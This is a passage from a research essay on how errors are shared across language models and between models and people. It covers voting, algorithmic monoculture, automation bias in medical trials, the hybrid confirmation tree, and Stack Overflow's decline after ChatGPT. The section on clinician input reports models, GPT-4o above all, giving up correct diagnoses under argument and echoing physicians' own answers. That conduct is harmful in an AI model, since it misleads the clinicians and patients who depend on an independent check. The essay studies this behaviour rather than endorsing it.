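The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905, while a majority vote of all 15 models scored 0.843. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so someone reading all 15 answers would almost always have seen the right one, but counting votes would often have led them to reject it.

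The vote did worse than the best model partly because it included weak ones. The 15 models averaged about 75% accuracy, and two scored below 60%. But if their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time. Shared errors therefore removed most of the benefit of voting. The majority still beat 11 of the 15 models, so a user who didn't know which model to trust would have done better by following the vote than by picking a model at random.

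Some of the shared errors came from problems with the questions. Of the ten hardest questions, two concerned an administrative resolution that the researchers hadn't included in the prompt, and one depended on a 2024 court ruling that was probably too recent for the models' training data. Another had a contradictory answer option, "thirty percent (10%)".

### Correcting for attractive wrong answers

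Two models can choose the same wrong option even if they have nothing particular in common, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose anyone who gets a question wrong has an 80% chance of choosing one tempting option and a 10% chance of choosing each of the other two. Two people who answered separately and were both wrong would then match 66% of the time (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²). That is about twice the one-third that Kim and colleagues treat as chance, and more than the 60% they found on Helm.

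Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, correct for this by using other models to measure how tempting the wrong answers are. They had 38 models answer questions from ten tests, five times each. For every pair of models, they took the cases in which at least one was wrong and calculated how often both gave the same wrong answer. They then used the other 36 models to estimate h, the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match. If the pair's error rates are p and q, the expected rate of shared wrong answers is

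expected = h × pq / (p + q − pq)

The fraction is the chance that both models are wrong, given that at least one is, if their errors fall on questions independently. The corrected score is the excess over this expectation, divided by the largest excess possible:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

If two models are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.04/0.36, or about 11%, of the cases in which at least one is wrong. With h at 66%, they should give the same wrong answer in about 7% of those cases. If they do so in 20%, κ is 0.14. Tieman and Markou's averages for different groups of pairs ranged from about 0.09 to 0.17. These values are much less dramatic than a figure like 87%, but they still mean more overlap than tempting options and chance would produce.

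The correction leaves in the overlap that arises because some questions are hard for every model. It also removes some of the overlap that matters most here, the shared errors that a second model would repeat and a well-informed colleague might catch. If all 38 models learned the same false claim from the internet, then when two of them were compared, the other 36 would make the claim look like an unusually tempting answer, and the correction would subtract the overlap it caused.

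Ding instead corrects for models' preferences for certain answer letters. Among 46 science questions, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15. They chose the same wrong option on 10 of those (67%), while their letter preferences would predict 31%. The result with Claude Sonnet 4.6 was similar. With Claude Opus 4.7, the models chose the same wrong option on 6 of 12, which could be chance.

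A second model doesn't help a user if it repeats the first one's mistake, whatever the reason. A colleague is a better check if they are less likely to find the same wrong answer tempting. In Zöller and colleagues' diagnostic study, wrong answers matched more often between two models than between a model and a doctor. If the wrong diagnoses had been equally tempting to models and doctors, the two rates should have been similar. This is good evidence that models share some mistakes that doctors don't, although the study used old models.

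### Algorithmic monoculture

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy an entire crop if all the plants are alike. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that sharing an algorithm can do harm even when nothing unusual happens and the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces.

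In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm available to both. The firms then choose in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. Human evaluators make independent errors, but firms that both use the algorithm get the same ranking. If the algorithm wrongly puts an excellent candidate near the bottom, both firms will miss that person, whereas a second human evaluator might have noticed them.

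Kleinberg and Raghavan consider two firms that can each use an algorithm or human evaluators to choose whom to hire. They prove that, under two fairly natural conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which the algorithm is better than the human evaluators and each firm does best to use it whatever the other does. Yet at that level, the two firms would hire better people overall if both relied on humans. Neither firm can fix this alone, because a firm that switches back to human evaluators gets worse results.

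Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that there is a limit to how bad this can get. For any number of firms and sources of advice, the total value of the people hired is at least half of what the best possible choice of sources would achieve. They consider this reassuring, though a loss of up to half is still large. The guarantee also assumes that each source is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. A source with a systematic bias can violate this assumption, and the guarantee weakens as the violation grows.

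Using different models restores only part of the lost variety. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms ranked applicants at random, almost everyone would get an interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview, even with 20 firms. Some of them may have been unsuitable, so this figure isn't an error rate. But if one model underrates an applicant, applying to more firms helps less than it would if the models' rankings were independent.

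People who ask an AI about a rash or a crashing program aren't competing for the answer, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. But a choice that makes sense for each of them can still harm the group.

### When a second model helps

A second model is more useful for flagging answers that may be wrong than for deciding which answer is right. In Kohli's main dataset, all nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 90.9% of those answers were right. When at least one model disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. About 250 of the majority's 280 errors were therefore on items where some model had disagreed. But the majority was also right on about 430 of the 681 items where models disagreed, so someone still has to work out which disagreements matter, and that takes either expertise or a reliable source.

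Using only two models gives fewer warnings. At the average error rate and correlation in Kohli's data, a second model would be right on about 41% of the items that the first got wrong, compared with about 67% if their errors were independent. That is still far better than no check. The second model may not need to write its own answer. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes measuring how low a probability the second model assigns to the first model's answer, which can expose errors that the first model made with confidence.

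The choice of second model matters too. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) tested every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among five models on 113 Metaculus questions. The best combination included Grok 4, which was only the third most accurate model on its own but whose forecasts were less like the others'. Leaving it out lowered the score by 1.7 points, on a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1, because the other could largely replace it. The researchers picked the best combination on the same questions they used to score it, so the exact figures are uncertain.

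Most users have no such data, and the company name is a poor guide. Tieman and Markou suggest comparing models' writing instead. They compressed pairs of responses to everyday prompts with a program like those that make zip files, which saves more space when the two texts share patterns. After they adjusted for simple differences in which characters the models used, the least similar pairs of models had a κ of about 0.09, roughly half that of the most similar pairs. This doesn't yet show that choosing dissimilar models would improve decisions.

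Combining models can work well even when their errors overlap. The effective number of sources measures how much independent information a group contains, not how accurate its members are, so a few very good sources can be more accurate than many mediocre ones. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) describes an earlier study in which the combined forecasts of 12 models were statistically indistinguishable from those of 925 people, though on only 31 questions. Combining models also improved diagnosis in Zöller and colleagues' study. In one public incident, discussed later, a second chatbot challenged a user's false belief.

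*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, reports that discussion among models improved accuracy when the models were different but not when they were copies of the same one. Giving each participant different evidence also made them less likely to follow one another. A user can similarly give the second model a document that the first didn't have. In the Colombian test, another model with the same gaps would probably have failed the questions about the missing resolution, whereas a colleague with a copy of the resolution could have corrected all 15.

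## Who answers first: the person or the AI

The error correlations between physicians and models come from studies in which both answered separately. In everyday use, one usually answers after seeing the other's answer. A doctor may read a chatbot's list of diagnoses before forming an opinion, or type a suspected diagnosis into the chat and ask for comments. The later answer is partly a copy of the earlier one, so a check that looked valuable when they answered separately may be worth much less. For this reason, Amoei and colleagues want hospitals to repeat their paired-error audit with clinicians who are using the model.

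### People who see the AI's answer first

Automation bias, first described in aviation, is the tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice or to miss what the machine fails to flag. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of this bias from a study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

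To tell whether advice changed someone's mind, we need to know their answer without it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, and again two weeks later with an AI's estimates in view. The AI improved their accuracy overall, but wrong advice turned correct first estimates into incorrect ones at a rate of about 7%. Earlier studies in other medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. On average, the experts gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight in their final answer as their own first estimate.

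*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether people who know how AI fails resist its bad advice. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients. Half were offered error-free recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The other half were offered recommendations in which the researchers had planted clinically significant errors for three of the six patients.

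The physicians didn't have to use the advice and could also look things up elsewhere. About 70% in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Three physicians who didn't know which group an answer came from then scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| | Error-free advice | Errors for three of six patients | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
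|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages appear to cover all six patients, including the three for whom both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the losses on the other three were about twice as large, roughly 28 and 37 points.

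The trial had no group without AI, so the loss combines two effects. Some physicians may have abandoned a correct diagnosis, while others would have been wrong anyway and only missed the help that the other group received. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of medical education, describes a study that also measured accuracy without AI. Wrong AI advice made the 223 health professionals in that study significantly less accurate than they were unaided, so bad advice can itself do harm.

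People can also trust AI too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them by one standard measure, yet seeing its output didn't improve their average accuracy, because they gave it too little weight. People make both mistakes because they must decide whether to believe the advice they see, and often can't tell good advice from bad. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar difficulty in a study relevant to AI oversight, where seeing the AI's answers helped people when it was right but not when it was wrong.

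### AI that sees the person's answer first

If the person answers first and then consults the AI, the person's answer can influence the AI's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested both orders with 70 US physicians in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, using a version of GPT-4 customised for joint diagnosis. Forty-three physicians diagnosed each case themselves and then pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The other 27 entered only the case and could read the AI's analysis before answering.

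Physicians were no more accurate when they answered before the AI than when the AI went first. They scored 82% when they answered first and 85% when the AI did, a difference that could easily be chance. Without AI they scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

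The AI also failed to give physicians an independent second opinion when they answered first. Everett and colleagues had instructed it to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers. To check whether this had worked, they sampled 29 cases from each group after the trial and counted how often the AI's list included all three diagnoses that a physician had proposed for the same patient. This happened in 3% of the sampled cases when the AI answered first, without seeing the physician's answers, and in 48% when it had them. For next steps, full overlap rose from 24% to 52%.

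The researchers planned this comparison only after the trial, and the sample covered just two of the six patients, but 14 cases against 1 is still a large difference. Nearly all physicians in both groups reported that the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their own diagnoses. Where the AI had only repeated what they typed, its agreement was no reason for more confidence.

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 published hospital cases. Each model diagnosed each case alone, then again after reading a simulated clinician's notes. When the notes left out the correct diagnosis, the rate at which the models listed it fell by 5.4 percentage points on average and by 29.8 points for GPT-4o, the model used in Qazi and colleagues' trial. The rate barely changed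 for several models with large reasoning budgets.

A model that resists a doctor's arguments is a better check on the doctor, but harder to correct when it is wrong. Lopez and colleagues also had the simulated clinician argue with each model. When GPT-4o was wrong, an argument for the correct diagnosis always changed its answer. But when it was right, an argument for a plausible wrong diagnosis changed its answer 97% of the time. GPT-5 with reasoning switched on gave up a correct diagnosis only 6% to 7% of the time, but it accepted a valid correction only about 27% of the time.

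Lopez and colleagues recommend that clinicians ask compliant models for a diagnosis before sharing their own. If a clinician has already shared an opinion, it helps to add that they aren't confident in it. In the three models tested, this recovered the accuracy lost to misleading notes and kept the benefit of good ones.

### A first answer that people later revise

A doctor and an AI could avoid influencing each other's diagnoses if the doctor wrote one down before reading the AI's and gave the AI only the case. But the doctor's diagnosis remains an independent check only if it is still given weight after the doctor has read the AI's.

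In *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) had five junior specialists diagnose 82 difficult endocrine cases alone and then revise their answers after seeing the output of PULSE, an AI system. Three other junior specialists and three residents had PULSE's output from the start. Both groups reached similar accuracy, but the final results of the specialists who answered first correlated more strongly with PULSE's (0.72 to 0.88) than those of the physicians who had used it throughout (0.29 to 0.75).

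In the 35 cases where PULSE's first choice was wrong, each specialist who had answered first was right in at most three after revising, while the other physicians were each right in between 3 and 14. With so few people, the gap may partly reflect who was in each group. Even so, a sincere first judgement offers little protection if the person then replaces it with the AI's answer.

### The hybrid confirmation tree

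In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a three-step procedure, called the hybrid confirmation tree, in which people don't have to weigh the AI's advice.

1. A person and an AI answer the same question without seeing each other's answers.
2. If the answers match, that answer stands.
3. If they differ, a second person answers, also without AI advice, and breaks the tie.

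Suppose a question has two possible answers, each person is right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a, and all errors are independent. The final answer can be right in three ways. The first person and the AI may both be right, which has probability ha. The first person may be right and the AI wrong, with the tie-breaker siding with the person, which has probability h(1−a)h. Or the first person may be wrong and the AI right, with the tie-breaker siding with the AI, which has probability (1−h)ah. Adding these gives

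P(correct) = ha + h²(1−a) + h(1−h)a

If people are right 75% of the time and the AI 80% of the time, this comes to 0.60 + 0.1125 + 0.15 = 0.8625, or 86.25%. Over 10,000 questions, the outcomes would be as follows.

| First person | AI | Questions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Right | Wrong | 1,500 | 1,125 |
| Wrong | Right | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 500 | 0 |

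The tie-breaker has to answer 35% of the questions, so the tree takes 1.35 human judgements per question. A majority vote of three people would be right 84.4% of the time and would take about 2.4 judgements per question, even if the third person voted only when the other two disagreed.

With people who are right 75% of the time, the tree stops improving on the AI alone once the AI is right 90% of the time. Beyond that point, the two people together overturn more correct AI answers than wrong ones. An organisation that adopts the tree would therefore need more accurate people as its AI improves, or would need to use people only on questions where the AI is weak.

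Shared errors also reduce the benefit, because nobody calls a tie-breaker when the first person and the AI make the same mistake. At an error correlation of 0.3, roughly the level in Zöller and colleagues' diagnostic study, both would be wrong on about 1,020 of the 10,000 questions instead of 500. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) calculate in an earlier paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree*, that if everyone's decisions are highly correlated, the tree can't beat both the AI alone and a three-person vote. But if people's decisions resemble one another's much more than they resemble the AI's, the tree can beat the vote even when the AI is somewhat less accurate than a person.

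### The tree compared with ordinary AI advice

Berger and colleagues compared the tree with ordinary AI advice on ten existing datasets, which contain about 41,800 human judgements on 3,220 cases. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying growths in the colon, spotting deepfakes and false headlines, and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. Every dataset had answers from people working alone and from people who had seen the AI's advice. The researchers simulated the tree by pairing people who had judged the same case and using the answers they had given without AI.

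The tree was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The average improvement was 4.45 points, with a 95% interval of 3.73 to 5.27. The tree needed a second person in 22% of cases for judging whether book reviews were positive, and in 49% for telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones.

Some of the datasets also included AI advice with explanations, and the tree did better than this advice in 11 of 16 comparisons. Its three losses all involved the hotel reviews, where people on their own were right only 51% of the time and so made poor tie-breakers. In other tasks, people did slightly worse in the tree than with AI advice if their tie-breaker was a low performer, but 6 to 17 points better if it was a high performer. Berger and colleagues therefore suggest saving senior staff for breaking ties.

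The tree adds a second person in a fifth to a half of the cases, while the person with AI advice works alone, so some of the 4.45 points may come from the extra person and not from keeping the judgements independent.

### When the AI is wrong

When the AI was wrong, the tree was about 12 points less accurate than people who had seen the AI's advice, and about 17 points less accurate than people with no AI. It was still more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time, and in those cases the tree was about 10 points more accurate than people who had seen the advice.

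The methods differ in how they settle a disagreement between a person and the AI. Berger and colleagues' average rates imply roughly these results per 1,000 cases.

| | Cases | Right with the tree | Right with AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, person wrong | 210 | 149 (71%) | 71 (34%) |
| AI wrong, person right | 130 | 61 (47%) | 104 (80%) |

Advised people mostly kept their own answers, whether or not the AI was right. When the AI's advice was wrong, they kept a correct answer 80% of the time, but they also rejected most of its good advice. Tie-breakers rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47% of the time, which is close to chance. They were probably less accurate on these cases because questions that an AI gets wrong are often hard for people too.

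In these datasets, the best defence against a wrong AI answer was a person who had already found the right answer and stuck to it. Handing the decision to an independent colleague lost more than half of those correct answers. The tree gained mainly because the colleague often confirmed a correct AI answer that the first person would have rejected. These results count against the simple argument that independent colleagues are valuable because they catch the AI's mistakes.

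Which method is better also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Compared with AI advice, the tree gives about 78 more correct answers per 1,000 cases where the AI was right and about 43 fewer where it was wrong. If wrongly accepting an AI's answer does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as wrongly rejecting one, people should see the advice and decide themselves.

Tie-breakers might do better in a real workplace. The people in the simulation didn't know anyone had disagreed, whereas a colleague who knows a case is disputed may examine it more carefully. The colleague could also ask both sides for their reasons, though this would expose them to the AI's influence again.

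### Why advice misled some people more than others

The order of events is one likely reason Qazi and colleagues' physicians lost so much accuracy, even though people keep their correct answers 80% of the time. The 80% applies only to people who started with the right answer. In six of the ten datasets, the same people had judged each case alone before seeing the advice, at least two weeks earlier in the colonoscopy studies. Qazi and colleagues' physicians could read ChatGPT's recommendation before forming any view, so some may never have formed their own answer first.

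The results are also closer to each other than they look. Suppose 75% of people answer correctly unaided. If the AI's advice is wrong and 80% of those people keep their answer, 60% will be right. If the advice is correct and 34% of the people who were wrong accept it, 83.5% will be right. The gap is 23.5 points, even though most people who knew the answer resisted the bad advice. If half of the cases came with wrong advice, as in Qazi and colleagues' trial, average accuracy would be about 12 points lower than with error-free advice, which is within the confidence intervals for both of the trial's outcomes.

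The trial's somewhat larger losses may be due to chance or to the kind of advice given. In most of the ten datasets, the AI gave a category or a probability, whereas ChatGPT writes fluent prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* says that fluent, assured language could plausibly make automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly.

Amoei and colleagues recommend a procedure for hospitals much like the one in the tree. Clinicians should judge each case before the AI or in parallel with it, and an independent second clinician should settle any disagreement. This is harder with open-ended questions than with yes-or-no ones, because someone has to decide whether two differently worded answers agree. It also requires a competent second person for a substantial share of cases, and a workplace where people have stopped consulting one another may struggle to find one.

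## Stack Overflow: answers corrected in public

For years, a programmer without a suitable colleague could get a second opinion from strangers on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website that opened in 2008. Anyone can post a programming problem, anyone can answer it, and the exchange stays public. The site releases its old posts as data, so researchers can study how it changed once users could ask ChatGPT instead.

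### How the forum checks an answer

Other users can vote a wrong answer down, explain the mistake in a comment, edit the text or post a competing answer. The person who asked can mark one answer as accepted, usually after trying it. Later readers with the same problem can add to the thread. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), a German article on the site's decline, gives the example of a note that a solution no longer works from version 3 onwards.

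A competing answer comes closest to an independent check, provided its author wrote it before reading the others. The asker's report that the code worked is based on a test rather than anyone's opinion.

Someone who gets code from a chatbot can still make that last check by running it. But code can run and still contain a security hole that an expert reading a public answer might have noticed. Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, point out that no community scrutinises a private chat and no searchable archive preserves it. If a chatbot gives a thousand people the same wrong answer, each has to discover the error alone, and the first to find it has no thread in which to warn the others.

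Public correction was never thorough, though. *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) looked at answers that users had noticed were out of date. Only 20.5% of them were ever updated, and more than half were probably already obsolete when posted. Readers who skipped the comments could easily miss the users' warnings. Acceptance is also a weak guarantee. Abdelaziz (2026), in *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It*, treats it as a sign of approval, not of correctness or security.

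### Why the site banned AI answers

Stack Overflow banned answers generated by ChatGPT on 5 December 2022, five days after the chatbot's release. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (Liu, 2026) reports that the moderators said these answers read well, were often wrong, and arrived faster than volunteers could check them. Before ChatGPT, writing a plausible answer took some knowledge and effort, which limited how many wrong ones the volunteers had to deal with.

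Some users probably ignored the ban. Kim, Vitale and colleagues compared people who had mostly asked questions before ChatGPT's release with people who had mostly answered them. After the release, those who had mostly asked questions posted more answers on average, and their answers became more similar to those GPT-3.5 gave to the same questions. The share of their answers that were accepted by the person asking fell immediately by about 2 percentage points and then kept falling. These results fit the moderators' account, but similar wording doesn't prove that someone used AI, and people asking questions may have come to prefer answers from established experts.

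Liu looked for signs of AI writing on 170 other Stack Exchange sites, using 56 words that language models overuse. On the third of sites where people edited answers least, these words became about 29% more common relative to ordinary words of similar frequency. On the most edited third, they didn't become more common. This difference tracked how often authors revised their own answers, and other people's revisions explained little more, so it is weak evidence that vigilant editors kept AI text out. On a typical site, authors had revised 27% of answers within 30 days and other people only 6%.

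### Errors in ChatGPT's answers in 2023

*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* by Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) is the best-known test of the moderators' complaint. They gave 517 Stack Overflow questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and compared its answers with the accepted human answers, official documentation and other sources. They found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers. The most common fault was misunderstanding the question. For example, when one user reported that a web page's upload area wasn't working, ChatGPT discussed file paths and server settings, while the human answer identified a missing label in the page's code.

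Kabir and colleagues then asked 12 programmers, nearly all of them students, to judge pairs of answers to some of these questions, one from ChatGPT and one from a person. The programmers could run the code and search the web, but they couldn't look at Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. They failed to recognise a wrong answer 39% of the time. Seven of them said that ChatGPT's thorough and readable explanations had convinced them.

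If each reader independently had a 39% chance of missing an error, three readers would all miss it about 6% of the time, and five readers about 1% of the time. The actual benefit of extra readers is smaller, because they often miss the same errors and many who notice a mistake don't report it. Still, a forum answer may have hundreds of readers, while an answer in a private chat usually has one.

These error rates are out of date. Researchers still cited the 52% figure in 2026, but it describes a model from 2022, and current models are far better at programming. A lower error rate weakens the case for asking the forum, but we can't tell from it whether people notice the remaining errors.

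### From 109,000 questions a month to fewer than 1,000

Activity on Stack Overflow had been falling for years before ChatGPT, so a simple before-and-after comparison would exaggerate the chatbot's effect. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared the site with four similar ones that ChatGPT should have affected less. Two were Russian and Chinese programming forums, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and two were mathematics forums, a subject ChatGPT was still bad at. Six months after ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow had about 25% fewer posts than if it had followed the same trend as the other sites. The true effect may have been larger, since some people on those sites were using ChatGPT too.

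Since then the number of questions has collapsed. KIberblick gives these monthly counts from the site's public database.

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT released) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The counts exclude deleted questions, so they shrink somewhat as moderators delete more. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* gives a count for July 2026 that had fallen to 1,175 by late October. Older months have had more time for deletions, so the real decline is probably steeper than the counts show.

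The number of questions had nearly halved before ChatGPT existed, which many programmers blame on the site's habit of closing questions as duplicates and its harsh tone towards beginners. The number then fell by about 99% from that lower level in less than four years. Nobody has a good estimate of how much of this later loss AI caused, because the comparison sites stopped being useful once their own users had capable models, but AI is the obvious candidate for the main cause. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) summarises the company's own surveys, in which the share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025.

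Stack Overflow disputes that the site is dying. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes the company's head of community, who argues that the knowledge hasn't disappeared and that people have changed how they get to it. The old answers do remain online, and AI models have learned from them. But an archive stays reliable only if people keep reading and correcting it, and there are no old answers about a programming library released this year.

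### Basic questions left first

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, asked which questions disappeared from Stack Overflow. They analysed more than two million questions about 30 programming languages, posted between November 2020 and November 2025. Python was the most common language on the site, so to measure difficulty they had a language model label a random sample of 54,600 Python questions as basic, intermediate or advanced.

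Before ChatGPT, basic questions made up 33.5% of Stack Overflow questions on average. Three years after its release, their share was about 6.7%, while advanced questions had risen from 15% to 53.8%. The exact shares depend on a fuzzy judgement of difficulty, since four trained people who labelled 324 questions all agreed on only 124. A second measure, the number of branches and loops in posted code, moved in the same direction but by much less, ending about 5% above its earlier trend across 13 programming languages.

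Advanced questions now make up a larger share of the total, but their number has probably fallen too. If the Python shares held for the whole of Stack Overflow, basic questions fell by 99% between November 2022 and December 2025, from about 36,600 a month to about 280, and advanced ones fell by 86%, from about 16,400 to about 2,200. Some of that would have happened anyway. Han and colleagues estimate that all questions fell by about 80% relative to the decline already under way, which would leave advanced questions about 28% below the number expected without ChatGPT.

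The loss of basic questions matters because more people can check the answers to them. Almost anyone who writes Python can see that a loop stops one step too early, but perhaps only a few dozen people can spot a mistake about a rarely used database driver. Common questions also attract more readers. In Kabir and colleagues' sample, the most popular questions averaged about 28,750 views and the least popular averaged 42. If one viewer in a thousand recognised an error and said so, a wrong answer to a popular question would draw about 29 objections, while a wrong answer to an unpopular one would have a 4% chance of drawing any.

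The public check was therefore strongest on the questions that people stopped posting first. These are also the questions where AI answers need checking least. Even GPT-3.5 was wrong less often on popular questions (45%) than on unpopular ones (58%), presumably because its training data contained more about them. But when a model gets a common question wrong, the error can reach many people, and none of them can see that others have run into it.

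Han and colleagues also conclude that the loss of basic questions was concentrated in common topics, where AI has plenty of material to learn from. The evidence for this is weaker. The weekly decline in the share of basic questions sped up by 0.13 percentage points in common topics and by 0.11 in rare ones. Only the first figure is statistically significant, but the two are almost the same size.

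Basic questions also brought in people who might later have checked answers. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) describes a study of seven Stack Exchange communities by Du and colleagues. Once ChatGPT was available, the share of new users still taking part a year later fell by nearly half on the sites whose questions AI handles best, while the committed regulars hardly changed. However, The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) reports that Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate. The studies cover different sites and measure activity differently, so both could be right.

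### Ethereum Stack Exchange as a test of causation

Ethereum Stack Exchange, a smaller site in the same network, shows how hard it is to separate the effects of AI from everything else. The site is for people who write smart contracts, which are programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain and often control large sums of money. Abdelaziz analysed all 54,637 questions posted there from 2016 to 2025.

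| Year | Questions | Median wait for a first answer (hours) | Answered questions with an accepted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 4,014 | 2.32 | 59.7% |
| 2018 | 10,392 | 1.36 | 48.4% |
| 2020 | 3,742 | 2.64 | 50.4% |
| 2022 | 8,316 | 3.35 | 40.2% |
| 2023 | 4,988 | 5.08 | 37.8% |
| 2024 | 2,411 | 8.43 | 37.5% |
| 2025 | 873 | 12.83 | 35.2% |

Since 2022, the number of questions on Stack Overflow has fallen by 90%, the median wait for an answer has nearly quadrupled, and the share of questions that received any answer has dropped from 82% to 69%. Because these figures leave out earlier years, they don't show that AI caused all of these changes.

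Most of the decline in accepted answers came before ChatGPT could have caused it. The share of answered questions with an accepted answer fell by 19.4 percentage points between 2016 and 2022, and by only 5 more after that. Experts' share of accepted answers also fell mostly before ChatGPT. Users with a reputation of at least 10,000 points, which they earn from other users' votes, wrote 53.5% of accepted answers in 2020 and 10.9% in 2022. Their share fell to 9% in 2024 and then rose to 23.6% in 2025, though that year had only 212 accepted answers.

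Even the fall in questions may have another cause, the slump in cryptocurrency markets in 2022 and 2023. During an earlier slump, between 2018 and 2020, the number of questions fell by 64%, and chatbots could not have been the cause. Abdelaziz concludes that the data can't separate the two causes without some outside measure of how many people were writing contracts. Questions had doubled again by 2021 after the first decline, but after 2022 they fell three years in a row. This difference suggests the market wasn't the only cause, but it doesn't show how much AI contributed.

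The early loss of experts is the most important result for the argument about checking. A community can lose most of its best checkers for reasons unrelated to AI, and anyone who began measuring in 2022 would miss the loss.

### Does AI leave experts the questions worth their time?

The same figures also support a more favourable reading. Volunteers who no longer have to keep explaining how to reverse a list can spend their time on problems that AI can't solve. The forum would then be smaller but more useful, and losing the basic questions would matter little, since AI answers them well and the archive already covers them.

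This reading predicts the shift towards advanced questions that Han and colleagues found. Kim, Vitale and colleagues found further support for it. In the first year after ChatGPT's release, the acceptance rate for habitual answerers' answers rose by about 2 percentage points, and these experienced users were more likely than others to ask about new topics.

Other results fit it less well. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no significant change in the votes posts received in the first six months, although the average post should have improved if AI had been removing the trivial ones. Posts by experienced users fell by about 22%, and posts by first-time users by only 8%. An earlier study they cite found a sharp fall among new users, so the evidence on who left first is mixed. Their data end in May 2023, and the shift towards harder questions may have come mostly afterwards, as models improved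 and more people used them.

On the Ethereum site, the questions didn't move towards topics with worse outcomes. Abdelaziz sorted them into 22 topics and calculated that the changed mix explained less than a tenth of a percentage point of the 9.4-point fall in accepted answers. The questions within each topic may still have become harder, which the topic labels wouldn't show. But a smaller share of the remaining questions was answered, when one would hope for a larger share if experts had gained time for hard problems.

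The favourable reading is probably right about which questions AI removed first, but less convincing about what the experts did next. Kim, Vitale and colleagues found that users who regularly answered questions wrote fewer answers after ChatGPT's release. By the end of 2025, the site also had far fewer advanced questions for them to answer.

### What would show that people catch fewer errors

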